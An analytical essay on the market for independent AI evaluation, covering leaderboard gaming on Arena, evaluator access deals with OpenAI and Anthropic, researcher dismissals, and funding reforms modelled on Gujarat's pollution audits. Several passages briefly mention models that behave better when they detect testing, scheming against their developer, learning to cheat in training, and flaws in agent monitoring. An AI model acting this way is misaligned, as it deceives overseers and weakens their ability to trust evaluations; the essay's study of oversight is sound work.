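Vehicle emissions testing suggests that assessors may compete by being lenient. In 2013, Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel published a study of 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Facilities with more local competitors passed considerably more vehicles and were more likely to lose the customers whose vehicles they failed. Restrictions on test prices left facilities with fewer legitimate ways to attract drivers, and drivers valued leniency, while the resulting pollution mostly affected other people.

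Like a garage that tests emissions, an evaluator that charges nothing cannot compete on price, and some developers may also value leniency. But a garage loses income when a driver goes elsewhere, while a donor-funded evaluator that loses a developer mainly loses access to its models and the experience of testing them. The emissions results are therefore most relevant to companies that charge for evaluations. A government inspector with a fixed budget would lose no revenue by failing a car, but would not necessarily be competent.

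The evidence on company audits is harder to summarise. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC audit most large listed companies. In a 2012 study of US audits, Wieteke Numan and Marleen Willekens found that an auditor's fees were higher when its closest competitor in the client's industry was further behind it in market share. Weak competition can therefore raise prices even in a market with several large firms.

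Findings on audit quality depend on what is compared. In a 2013 study of 42 countries, Jere Francis, Paul Michas and Scott Seavey found that Big Four clients reported higher-quality earnings where the four firms together had a larger share of the market, but lower-quality earnings where the business was concentrated in fewer of the four. In the same year, Nathan Newton, Dechun Wang and Michael Wilkins reported that US companies in areas with more competition among auditors were more likely to have to correct their accounts later.

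Large auditors can spread the cost of training and specialised knowledge over many clients, and an evaluator can similarly reuse its test tasks, so a market with few assessors need not produce worse work. The comparison is otherwise weak for most evaluators, because the law requires listed companies to hire an auditor, while a developer can often decline an evaluation. It is weaker still for a public institute, which does not have to win clients.

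### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The best evidence of selective disclosure in AI comes from a single evaluator. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has run a public leaderboard since 2023. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operator converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B is:

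P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(r_B − r_A)))

The models' scores are r_A and r_B, and α sets the scale. The leaderboard uses a scale similar to that of chess ratings, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. The paper discloses that most of its researchers work for Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard. They found that some developers privately tested several unreleased variants of a model and published only the best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. Because the variants were anonymous, the researchers identified them by asking each one who had made it, a method they acknowledge is only approximate.

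Singh and colleagues then tried private testing themselves. They submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which received scores of 1069 and 1052, and four other models scored between them. Two different candidates for a larger model received 1097 and 1059, with nine others in between. They also simulated the gain from testing many variants, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

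The operator, then called LMArena, disputed the size of the effect. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It estimates that choosing the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points, and says this bias fades as new votes arrive. It also notes that the confidence intervals for the two identical copies overlap, so the gap between them could be statistical noise.

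The best-of-n formula helps reconcile these figures. The intervals for the identical copies were about ±21 points. If they are 95% intervals, σ is about 11 points, so publishing the better of two identical copies would add about 6 points, and publishing the best of 27 about 21. LMArena's figure of 11 points implies a σ of about 5, which is plausible with more votes. Luck could therefore add perhaps 10 to 20 points, enough to pass several close rivals but far less than 100.

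Any larger gain must come from real differences between variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the leaderboard, argues that such gains are not a problem because benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find their best model. This argument is sound if the variant that voters like best is also better for other users and is the one those users get.

Llama 4 failed the latter condition. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised to please human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025), and promised to add the ordinary public version. Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on Arena data improves a model more generally. When they raised the share of such data in one stage of training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the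 benefits on other tasks were limited. LMArena replied that the gain would not necessarily appear on the live leaderboard, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. Singh and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and leaderboard results, but it could weaken once developers start training for one of them.

The leaderboard's rules have changed since then, though less than its critics wanted. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing the scores of all private variants and strictly limiting their number, for example to three at a time. LMArena first proposed to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, goes further. It covers any released model that Arena first tested anonymously and marks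 the model's score as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes, though it does not specify how many. Arena also publishes a list of retired models and a log of changes to its methods, and developers can no longer stop the test of a public model once it has begun. But they may still test multiple private variants, with no fixed limit on the number, and withdraw them without publishing the results.

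Votes cast after release correct for luck fairly well. If the winning variant has 3,000 private votes and receives another 3,000 after release, the part of its score due to luck falls by about half. The new votes do not show how many variants the developer discarded, or whether it chose the one it released for qualities that only please Arena's voters.

Arena had become the standard leaderboard by the time of the dispute, and Meta could make many attempts on it without going to other evaluators. A second leaderboard with the same rules could have given Meta more attempts, while one that published everything could have exposed the difference between the two versions of Llama 4. An evaluator funded by public or charitable money could offer the same private tests, so the problem does not depend on fees. Long evaluations by specialists are harder to repeat 27 times, but a developer can still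 practise on any tasks the evaluator has published.

### Public evaluators alongside private ones

Governments often do the testing themselves when errors could be dangerous and hard to detect. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine oversight regimes in industries such as aviation, finance and telecommunications, mainly in the US. Public bodies did more of the work where third parties could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive, or companies' claims were expensive to verify. In aviation, public bodies help devise the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only supervise them.

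Stein and colleagues recommend a similar division for AI. Public bodies would take part directly in safety-critical tests that need deep access to a model, while private evaluators under public oversight could compete to assess governance, security and how a model behaves through its ordinary interface. Their study is evidence of how governments divide the work, but it did not measure how accurate each regime was. The proposal is still consistent with the reputation argument, because competition is least likely to keep private evaluators honest where outsiders rarely discover their mistakes.

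Readers can still get a selective picture when a public institute evaluates a model. If the institute reports only to its own government while private evaluators' favourable findings appear in the developer's system card, only the government can compare those findings with the institute's.

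## What keeps new evaluators out and gives developers power over those already in?

Outsiders can compare evaluators' findings only if more than one evaluator can examine the same model closely, and the developer decides which evaluators can. In Baumol's theory, the threat of entry restrains existing suppliers when a newcomer has no disadvantage in technology or perceived quality and can recover its spending if it leaves. A new evaluator meets neither condition. It also needs the developer's permission, which it can't be sure of getting however much it spends.

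### What a newcomer has to build

A developer is unlikely to show confidential records to a group that cannot protect them, so a newcomer needs good security before it has any work. METR, for example, periodically reviews staff access, automatically escalates alerts left unresolved for 12 hours, and runs security tests and audits at least once a year. Most spending on security cannot be recovered if the evaluator leaves the market. Deeper access also requires more protection. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that evaluators need to examine a model's internals as well as its answers, and describes safeguards for both sides.

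A developer can spare the evaluator some of this cost by having it work on site. When METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents in the summer of 2026, they used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This makes entry cheaper, but the evaluator then depends on the developer for equipment as well as data.

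Salaries are mostly not sunk costs, since an evaluator that closes stops paying them, but it can't recover what it spent on training staff. Conflict-of-interest rules make the staff shortage worse. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluations of that developer, so a recruit from OpenAI who still holds its shares cannot work on the company they know best.

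Test tasks are sunk costs too, and they lose value once developers have seen them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need secrecy, for example for test questions that a developer must not see in advance. Withholding prompts can slow the loss of value. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the benchmark publisher MLCommons keeps prompts in reserve to rotate in, and researchers at Google DeepMind describe testing in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. In a confidential biosecurity benchmark, the secure computation took just over a minute, so secrecy need not add much computing time.

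If a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, hiding the questions doesn't help. This is why Apollo Research wants evaluators to have deeper access. As ordinary tests become less informative, evaluators will depend more on what developers agree to show them.

Reputation takes the longest to acquire. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or parts of them, between October 2025 and November 2026, according to its updates page. One of these, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), covered a report that relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which Anthropic had already shared with METR during other joint work. A newcomer with equally good methods would still know less about Anthropic. METR also charges nothing, so a newcomer could not win the work by offering a lower price.

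Entry is easier for people with a reputation or a large company behind them. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in January 2026, and its founding framework had 47 co-authors, as MINT Lab notes. Faculty had Accenture's money and customers behind it when Anthropic chose it as an embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside the developer with nearly the same access as employees.

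### Why a refusal is so costly

Buyer power is a customer's ability to obtain better terms because its suppliers have few other customers. Evaluators can sell to only a handful of frontier developers, and each developer also controls access to its own models, which is the evaluator's main input. If OpenAI refuses an evaluator access to an unreleased model, no other developer can provide it. The evaluator can still test released models, but it loses pre-release testing, the part of its market where outsiders know least about the models.

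Access was a problem from the start. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early testing with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies as informal pilots, and calls for formal arrangements with commitments on access. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which said of its work on GPT-4 that it would need to experiment on the final version and train the model further itself to reach a reliable judgment.

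Developers' discretion over access makes sunk costs a stronger deterrent to entry. Suppose a new evaluator must spend $3 million on security, training and tasks before any developer will admit it, and its donors value the resulting work at $5 million. Entry is worthwhile only if the chance of access is above 60%. Once the evaluator has spent the money, the developer can demand a narrower scope and a say over publication, which reduce the value of the work to $1 million. The evaluator is still better off accepting than walking away with nothing, a problem economists call hold-up. An evaluator that foresees such terms will not enter, since even certain access would return only a third of its spending. A binding promise of access on fixed terms could therefore attract entrants even if the cost of evaluations did not fall.

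Some evaluators depend on developers more than others. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research writes in a LessWrong discussion that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten Redwood's existence, because it does not rely on them much. METR specialises in work that requires access from developers. But it has some bargaining power, because few groups are as well known, and after a public incident a developer needs an evaluator that people will believe.

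### Two days become six

In the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first planned for METR and Redwood to spend two days on site. According to Reuters, the work took six days over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had flagged gaps in the data. If they had finished in two days, they would have had to report on an incomplete record, perhaps without knowing how much was missing.

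OpenAI redacted non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers also revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. They feared discouraging future invitations, and this influenced their drafting and redactions. That fear could have arisen without any threat from OpenAI.

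The terms were tighter for the test of OpenAI's monitoring system, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI accompanied the two researchers on site and received the full 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. Readers of such a summary cannot tell whether a missing topic was unimportant or confidential. The evaluators told Reuters they expected more transparency in future.

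### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company also need its employees to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He said OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

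Balesni gave a similar account. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI rejects these accounts. It said the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. According to TheZvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. The company has not said publicly what else happened, so outsiders cannot judge whose account is right. It said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which urged it to keep working with outside evaluators.

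The dismissals could make employees more cautious even if OpenAI's account is correct. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared that their personal phones would be searched for messages to outsiders. He is a party to the dispute, but an employee who doesn't know which disclosure led to Korbak's dismissal has good reason to tell evaluators less.

### The October negotiations

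In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters, citing two people familiar with the private talks that followed, reported that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

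The companies described their practices differently. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it said, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

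Editorial control and confidentiality are hard to separate, because the same fact may be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, knowing how a developer rewards a model during training could help a competitor copy the method, and could also help explain why the model learned to cheat. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has drawbacks.

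Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators is a barrier to entry. New evaluators have the most need to build credibility, and they gain it by publishing findings that a developer dislikes, which is hard if the developer has to approve their reports. Anthropic does have a reason to treat them differently, since a group it has never worked with may misread internal evidence or mishandle secrets.

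### Working for two developers at once

The talks also covered two measures against leaks. Company employees might watch embedded evaluators as they work, and evaluators embedded at one developer might have to stay away from other developers during that time. An observer could stop someone from copying files but might also discourage employees from speaking freely.

The case for barring evaluators from working for rival developers is that evaluators cannot forget what they have seen. Someone who learns how Anthropic trains a model could influence work at OpenAI without taking any documents, and Anthropic would struggle to prove it in court. Both companies may also soon sell shares to the public at very high valuations, so leaks could be expensive. If a bar made developers confident enough to share more, each evaluation could become more thorough.

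If a bar applied to whole organisations, each evaluator could work for only one developer. An evaluator that works equally for four developers loses a quarter of its work if one withdraws access, but an evaluator with only one developer would lose all of it. Costs would also rise. In the earlier example, human baselines for 50 tasks cost $240,000, or $60,000 per developer if one evaluator uses them for four developers. Four separate evaluators would spend $960,000 in total unless they shared the results.

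Apollo Research makes a related argument about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Developers know their own training runs better than outsiders can, but detecting scheming requires different skills. If such assessments become normal practice, an evaluator can bring those skills together and use the same research for several developers.

Scores would also be harder to compare. Suppose two developers' models are equally safe, but evaluators differ in strictness, with a standard deviation of 5 points on a 100-point scale. If a different evaluator scores each model, differences in strictness alone will produce a gap of at least 10 points about 16% of the time. Having the same evaluator score both models removes this gap, provided it is equally strict each time.

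However, developers can prevent comparison without prohibiting it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, let the companies approve which non-public information it could disclose, and then published a joint report. Buck Shlegeris says that comparing developers using the joint report is very hard by design. He argues that comparisons help put pressure on companies but give them more to lose by sharing secrets with the evaluator.

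Developers can also protect their secrets in narrower ways. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for rivals, and that the METR team at Anthropic is separate from the rest of METR. METR could therefore reach an agreement with OpenAI in November while it had staff inside Anthropic. It can use the same methods at both companies, but the separation limits how far its staff can compare what they learn.

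### What the developers agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement with Faculty on 18 September and its arrangement with METR on 15 October. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The terms of these deals differ a good deal.

| Developer and evaluator | Work | Staff and time, where known | Main limits |
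|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Faculty | Testing models, their alignment and safeguards | – | Details unsettled at announcement |
| Anthropic, METR | Risk assessments | Six people | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or architecture |
| OpenAI, Apollo | Whether models could subvert their developer undetected | Six people, four months | OpenAI pre-approves the staff Apollo can interview |
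| OpenAI, METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | – | One run; a wider test of monitoring still under negotiation |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | No public results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | – | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the most generous. METR's staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto the findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material.

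METR is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing for evaluators. Those in the middle tier get less information but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. A newcomer can move up, but Anthropic decides whether it does. SecureBio starts in the lowest tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish.

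Apollo will publish two reports from its work at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, according to the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, TheZvi. This improves on the summer test, when the evaluators could not disclose redactions.

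Payment arrangements also vary. Anthropic pays Accenture for Faculty's work, and in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, so Accenture could lose more than an evaluation contract if it fell out with Anthropic. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic was discussing pilots that other non-profits would also fund themselves. Press accounts of OpenAI's November agreements don't mention any fees. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined.

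### Did they keep the September pledges?

Anthropic has largely kept its promise of employee-like access, but so far only for METR. The company says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot share everything relevant to safety with the public, and that evaluators should close the gap between what it knows and what outsiders know. The missing architecture details leave part of that gap open. Anthropic's other partnerships are at an early stage, with less access and weaker publication rights.

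OpenAI's agreements fall short of the employee-like access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An ordinary employee could do both. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the evaluators' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI's own terms support much of the criticism. The company acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

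The four assignments are also limited in subject matter. TheZvi points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main purpose of embedded evaluators. He still thinks the projects are worthwhile and the partners credible.

OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Embedded evaluators also get more access than ordinary outside testers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assignment. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which may be an early test of OpenAI's promise to go further. The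 plan includes more models, deeper access to OpenAI's alignment tests, and information on how the results affect decisions to release a model.

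## Does it help to change who chooses and pays the evaluator?

In each agreement that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in autumn 2026, the developer chose its own evaluator, and Anthropic also pays for Faculty's work. The best evidence on what happens when someone else chooses and pays comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution control board. By 2009, the board, the auditors and the plants all regarded the reports as unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test new rules on all 473 plants subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Most were textile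 factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new rules for two years, while the other 240 kept hiring and paying their own auditors.

The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was less than proper measurements cost.
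3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, but 59% were above it in the repeat measurements. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some misreporting continued under the new rules, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

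About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, a 28% reduction according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the trial. Water pollution and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports changed behaviour where the board was likely to act on them. Similarly, an accurate AI evaluation will do little good if nobody would delay a release because of it.

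The trial can't show which of the four parts caused the results, because every plant under the new rules got all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements has a reason to skip them, no matter who assigned the auditor.

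The study gives some clues about which parts of the new rules mattered. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from picking better firms. Reported pollution at those plants had declined through the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. But the researchers did not randomise the start of accuracy pay, so something else could have changed at the same time.

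Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. In January 2015 the board began assigning auditors at random and setting their fees, but by 2019 it had not introduced on-site repeat measurements, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which supported the trial. The Odisha and Andhra Pradesh boards both looked into the model but did not change their rules. The 80% reduction in false reports is therefore evidence for a stricter system than the one Gujarat now runs. If fear of a repeat visit did much to keep auditors honest, the statewide scheme may work considerably less well.

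### Random assignment in Italian towns

A reform in Italy gives better evidence on the effect of random assignment alone. Local governments used to choose their own budget auditors and could reappoint them. A 2011 law replaced this with random assignment. The law's other provisions took effect immediately, but each town switched to random assignment only when its current auditor's term ended (Accounting Today, *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*), so researchers could compare towns that had switched with towns that had not.

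Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that assigning auditors at random cut their connections with mayors. Towns' net surpluses and debt repayments improved significantly and lastingly, especially where the risk of a mayor capturing the auditor had been highest. However, these financial results do not directly measure whether the audits became more accurate.

The improvement was also larger where the auditors had more expertise. Vannutelli suggests a possible trade-off between bias and information, since an auditor drawn by lot may be more impartial than the mayor's choice but know less. AI evaluation could face the same trade-off. If a lottery replaced METR with an evaluator that had never seen Anthropic's systems, the new evaluator might have less to lose by criticising the company but would probably find fewer problems.

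### Rotation and limits on other services

Two milder reforms leave the choice of assessor to the client. Mandatory rotation makes the client change assessors after a fixed period, and limits on other services stop an assessor from selling services such as consulting to a company it assesses.

Gujarat already had a form of rotation before the trial, which limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, yet false reports were common. Rotation shortens each relationship, but the client still picks the successor, so a lenient auditor that has to leave one plant can expect another plant to hire it. This is only one case, and misreporting might have been worse without the rule, but it suggests that rotation alone does little where clients want leniency.

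Rotation also has drawbacks. Suppose an evaluator must spend $600,000 learning how a developer's systems work before it can test them properly. Changing evaluators every six years would cost an average of $100,000 a year, and changing every two years would cost $300,000. For similar reasons, Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better in complex fields such as financial auditing. Some areas of AI also have very few specialists. If only two groups can test for biological risks, a developer that has to rotate will alternate between them, and each will know the developer can invite it back.

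Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of auditor rotation before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but the Act did not include it. Companies listed in the UK must rotate auditors, and Koivula and Tlaie want a similar rule for AI.

US law restricts the other services that auditors and rating agencies can sell to the companies they assess. Supporters of these limits usually cite the collapse of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from the company. One scandal isn't enough evidence to judge how often consulting work corrupts an audit, or how much the restrictions have helped. In Gujarat, misreporting was widespread when plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, so even a small audit fee can create a conflict of interest.

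Such a limit would hardly affect METR, which takes no money from AI companies. The limit could exclude Scale AI, which sells training data to developers, and Faculty's owner, Accenture, which has other business with Anthropic. But Accenture might then invest less in evaluation than it has planned.

### A pooled fund

Five arrangements would go further and take the choice of evaluator, the payment, or both away from the developer.

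| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Tried on frontier AI? | Closest evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers, perhaps with governments | Not for assigning evaluators | Gujarat, as part of a package |
| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator, by lot | Developers or a fund | No | Gujarat and Italian towns |
| Public provision | The government | Taxpayers | Yes, in the UK and US | Oversight of other industries |
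| Philanthropy | Usually the developer | Donors | Yes, for example METR | – |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer | Developers, through premiums | No | Fire and cyber insurance |

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each large developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund, decide which evaluators qualify, and select and pay them. An evaluator that wanted more work would have to satisfy the non-profit instead of the developer. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants both companies and governments to contribute, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

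Research on credit ratings provides some support for changing who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia, who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding, but the company's June 2026 policy framework is more cautious. Anthropic (2026) recommended that governments either fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, and listed a common industry fund as one safeguard that independence rules "could include". Under the framework, each developer would engage at least one qualified evaluator, so it would still choose its evaluator unless the government added a further rule.

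Koivula and Tlaie estimate that the levy would raise about $10 million to $50 million from each of the largest companies. If five developers each spent $50 billion on the relevant buildings and equipment, the levy would raise $25 million from each, or $125 million a year in total. If administration took 10%, the fund would have $112.5 million left for evaluations.

The costs below assume $500,000 a year per researcher, as in the earlier estimate of METR's costs. They also assume $400,000 for computing power per four-month period or short inquiry, roughly the value of the credits METR used in the Hugging Face investigation. The amounts for test tasks, security and management are guesses.

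| Type of evaluation | Staff | Computing power | Other costs | Total | Number per year | Researchers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people for four weeks | $0.12m | $0.4m | $0.08m | $0.6m | 187 | 45 |
| Six people for four months | $1.0m | $0.4m | $0.6m | $2.0m | 56 | 112 |
| Six people all year | $3.0m | $1.2m | $0.8m | $5.0m | 22 | 132 |

If the fund bought only four-month evaluations, each developer would get about 11 a year, but this would take 112 full-time researchers, more than twice METR's entire staff. The fund would probably run out of qualified people to hire before it ran out of money, at least in its first years, and spending the whole budget at once would mainly push up salaries.

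The sums are also less impressive compared with current donations. METR alone raised $71 million in commitments in six months. A levy's main advantage would be a steadier income, which the fund could spread among evaluators that donors overlook.

Capital spending is a poor basis for the levy, because a developer that rents its chips may do little capital spending. If two of the five developers rented all their computing power, the levy would raise $75 million instead of $125 million. A levy on spending on computing power, whether owned or rented, would avoid this problem.

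A voluntary fund would also give developers collective power over evaluators. One of five equal contributors could threaten to leave over a harsh report and withdraw a fifth of the fund's income, which would affect every evaluator. A legal duty to pay would remove that threat. The Gujarat trial did not test how polluters would react to such a duty, because the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves. The statewide scheme does require plants to pay a fixed charge for each audit, according to J-PAL.

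A fund also wouldn't give evaluators access to unreleased models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's State Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want developers to let them back in. METR has a similar fear even though it takes no fees. A fund would therefore work best alongside a law that required developers to admit the evaluators the fund chose.

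### Assignment by a regulator

In its June framework, Anthropic also suggests a way to stop evaluation shopping. Government agencies could rate evaluators by criteria set in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. Developers could then no longer reward lenient evaluators with more work, and evaluators could get more work by earning better ratings.

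Random assignment is easier when there are many similar suppliers. In the first year of the Gujarat trial, 42 audit firms took the same kinds of readings with standard methods. A lottery among all AI evaluators might send a hacking specialist to test for biological risks, so the regulator would have to hold a separate lottery in each field. If a field had only two evaluators, each would have a 50% chance of being assigned the same developer again, so it might not want to upset that developer.

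The regulator would also have to judge the evaluators' work, and could do so with repeat measurements, as in Gujarat. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the tests, using the same version of the model and the same access. If each repeated test cost as much as the original, the fund in the example could pay for about 47 four-month evaluations with checks, instead of 56 without. Siegel-Singh proposes a cheaper check, in which evaluators share their results so they can judge the quality of each other's work.

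Repeating a test would reveal skipped work and invented numbers. It would help less with questions of judgment, because two honest evaluators can disagree much more about an AI model than two engineers would about a water sample. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. In such cases, accuracy pay like that used in Gujarat could do harm. If an evaluator earned more when its result matched a second evaluator's, both would have a reason to use the most conventional methods, and they might miss the same dangers.

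### Public and philanthropic money

The UK's AISI and its US counterpart CAISI already test models themselves, so government testing has more of a track record in AI than lotteries or levies. Salaried government staff don't lose a fee if they report bad results. Anthropic thinks a government agency could eventually supplement private evaluators or even replace them.

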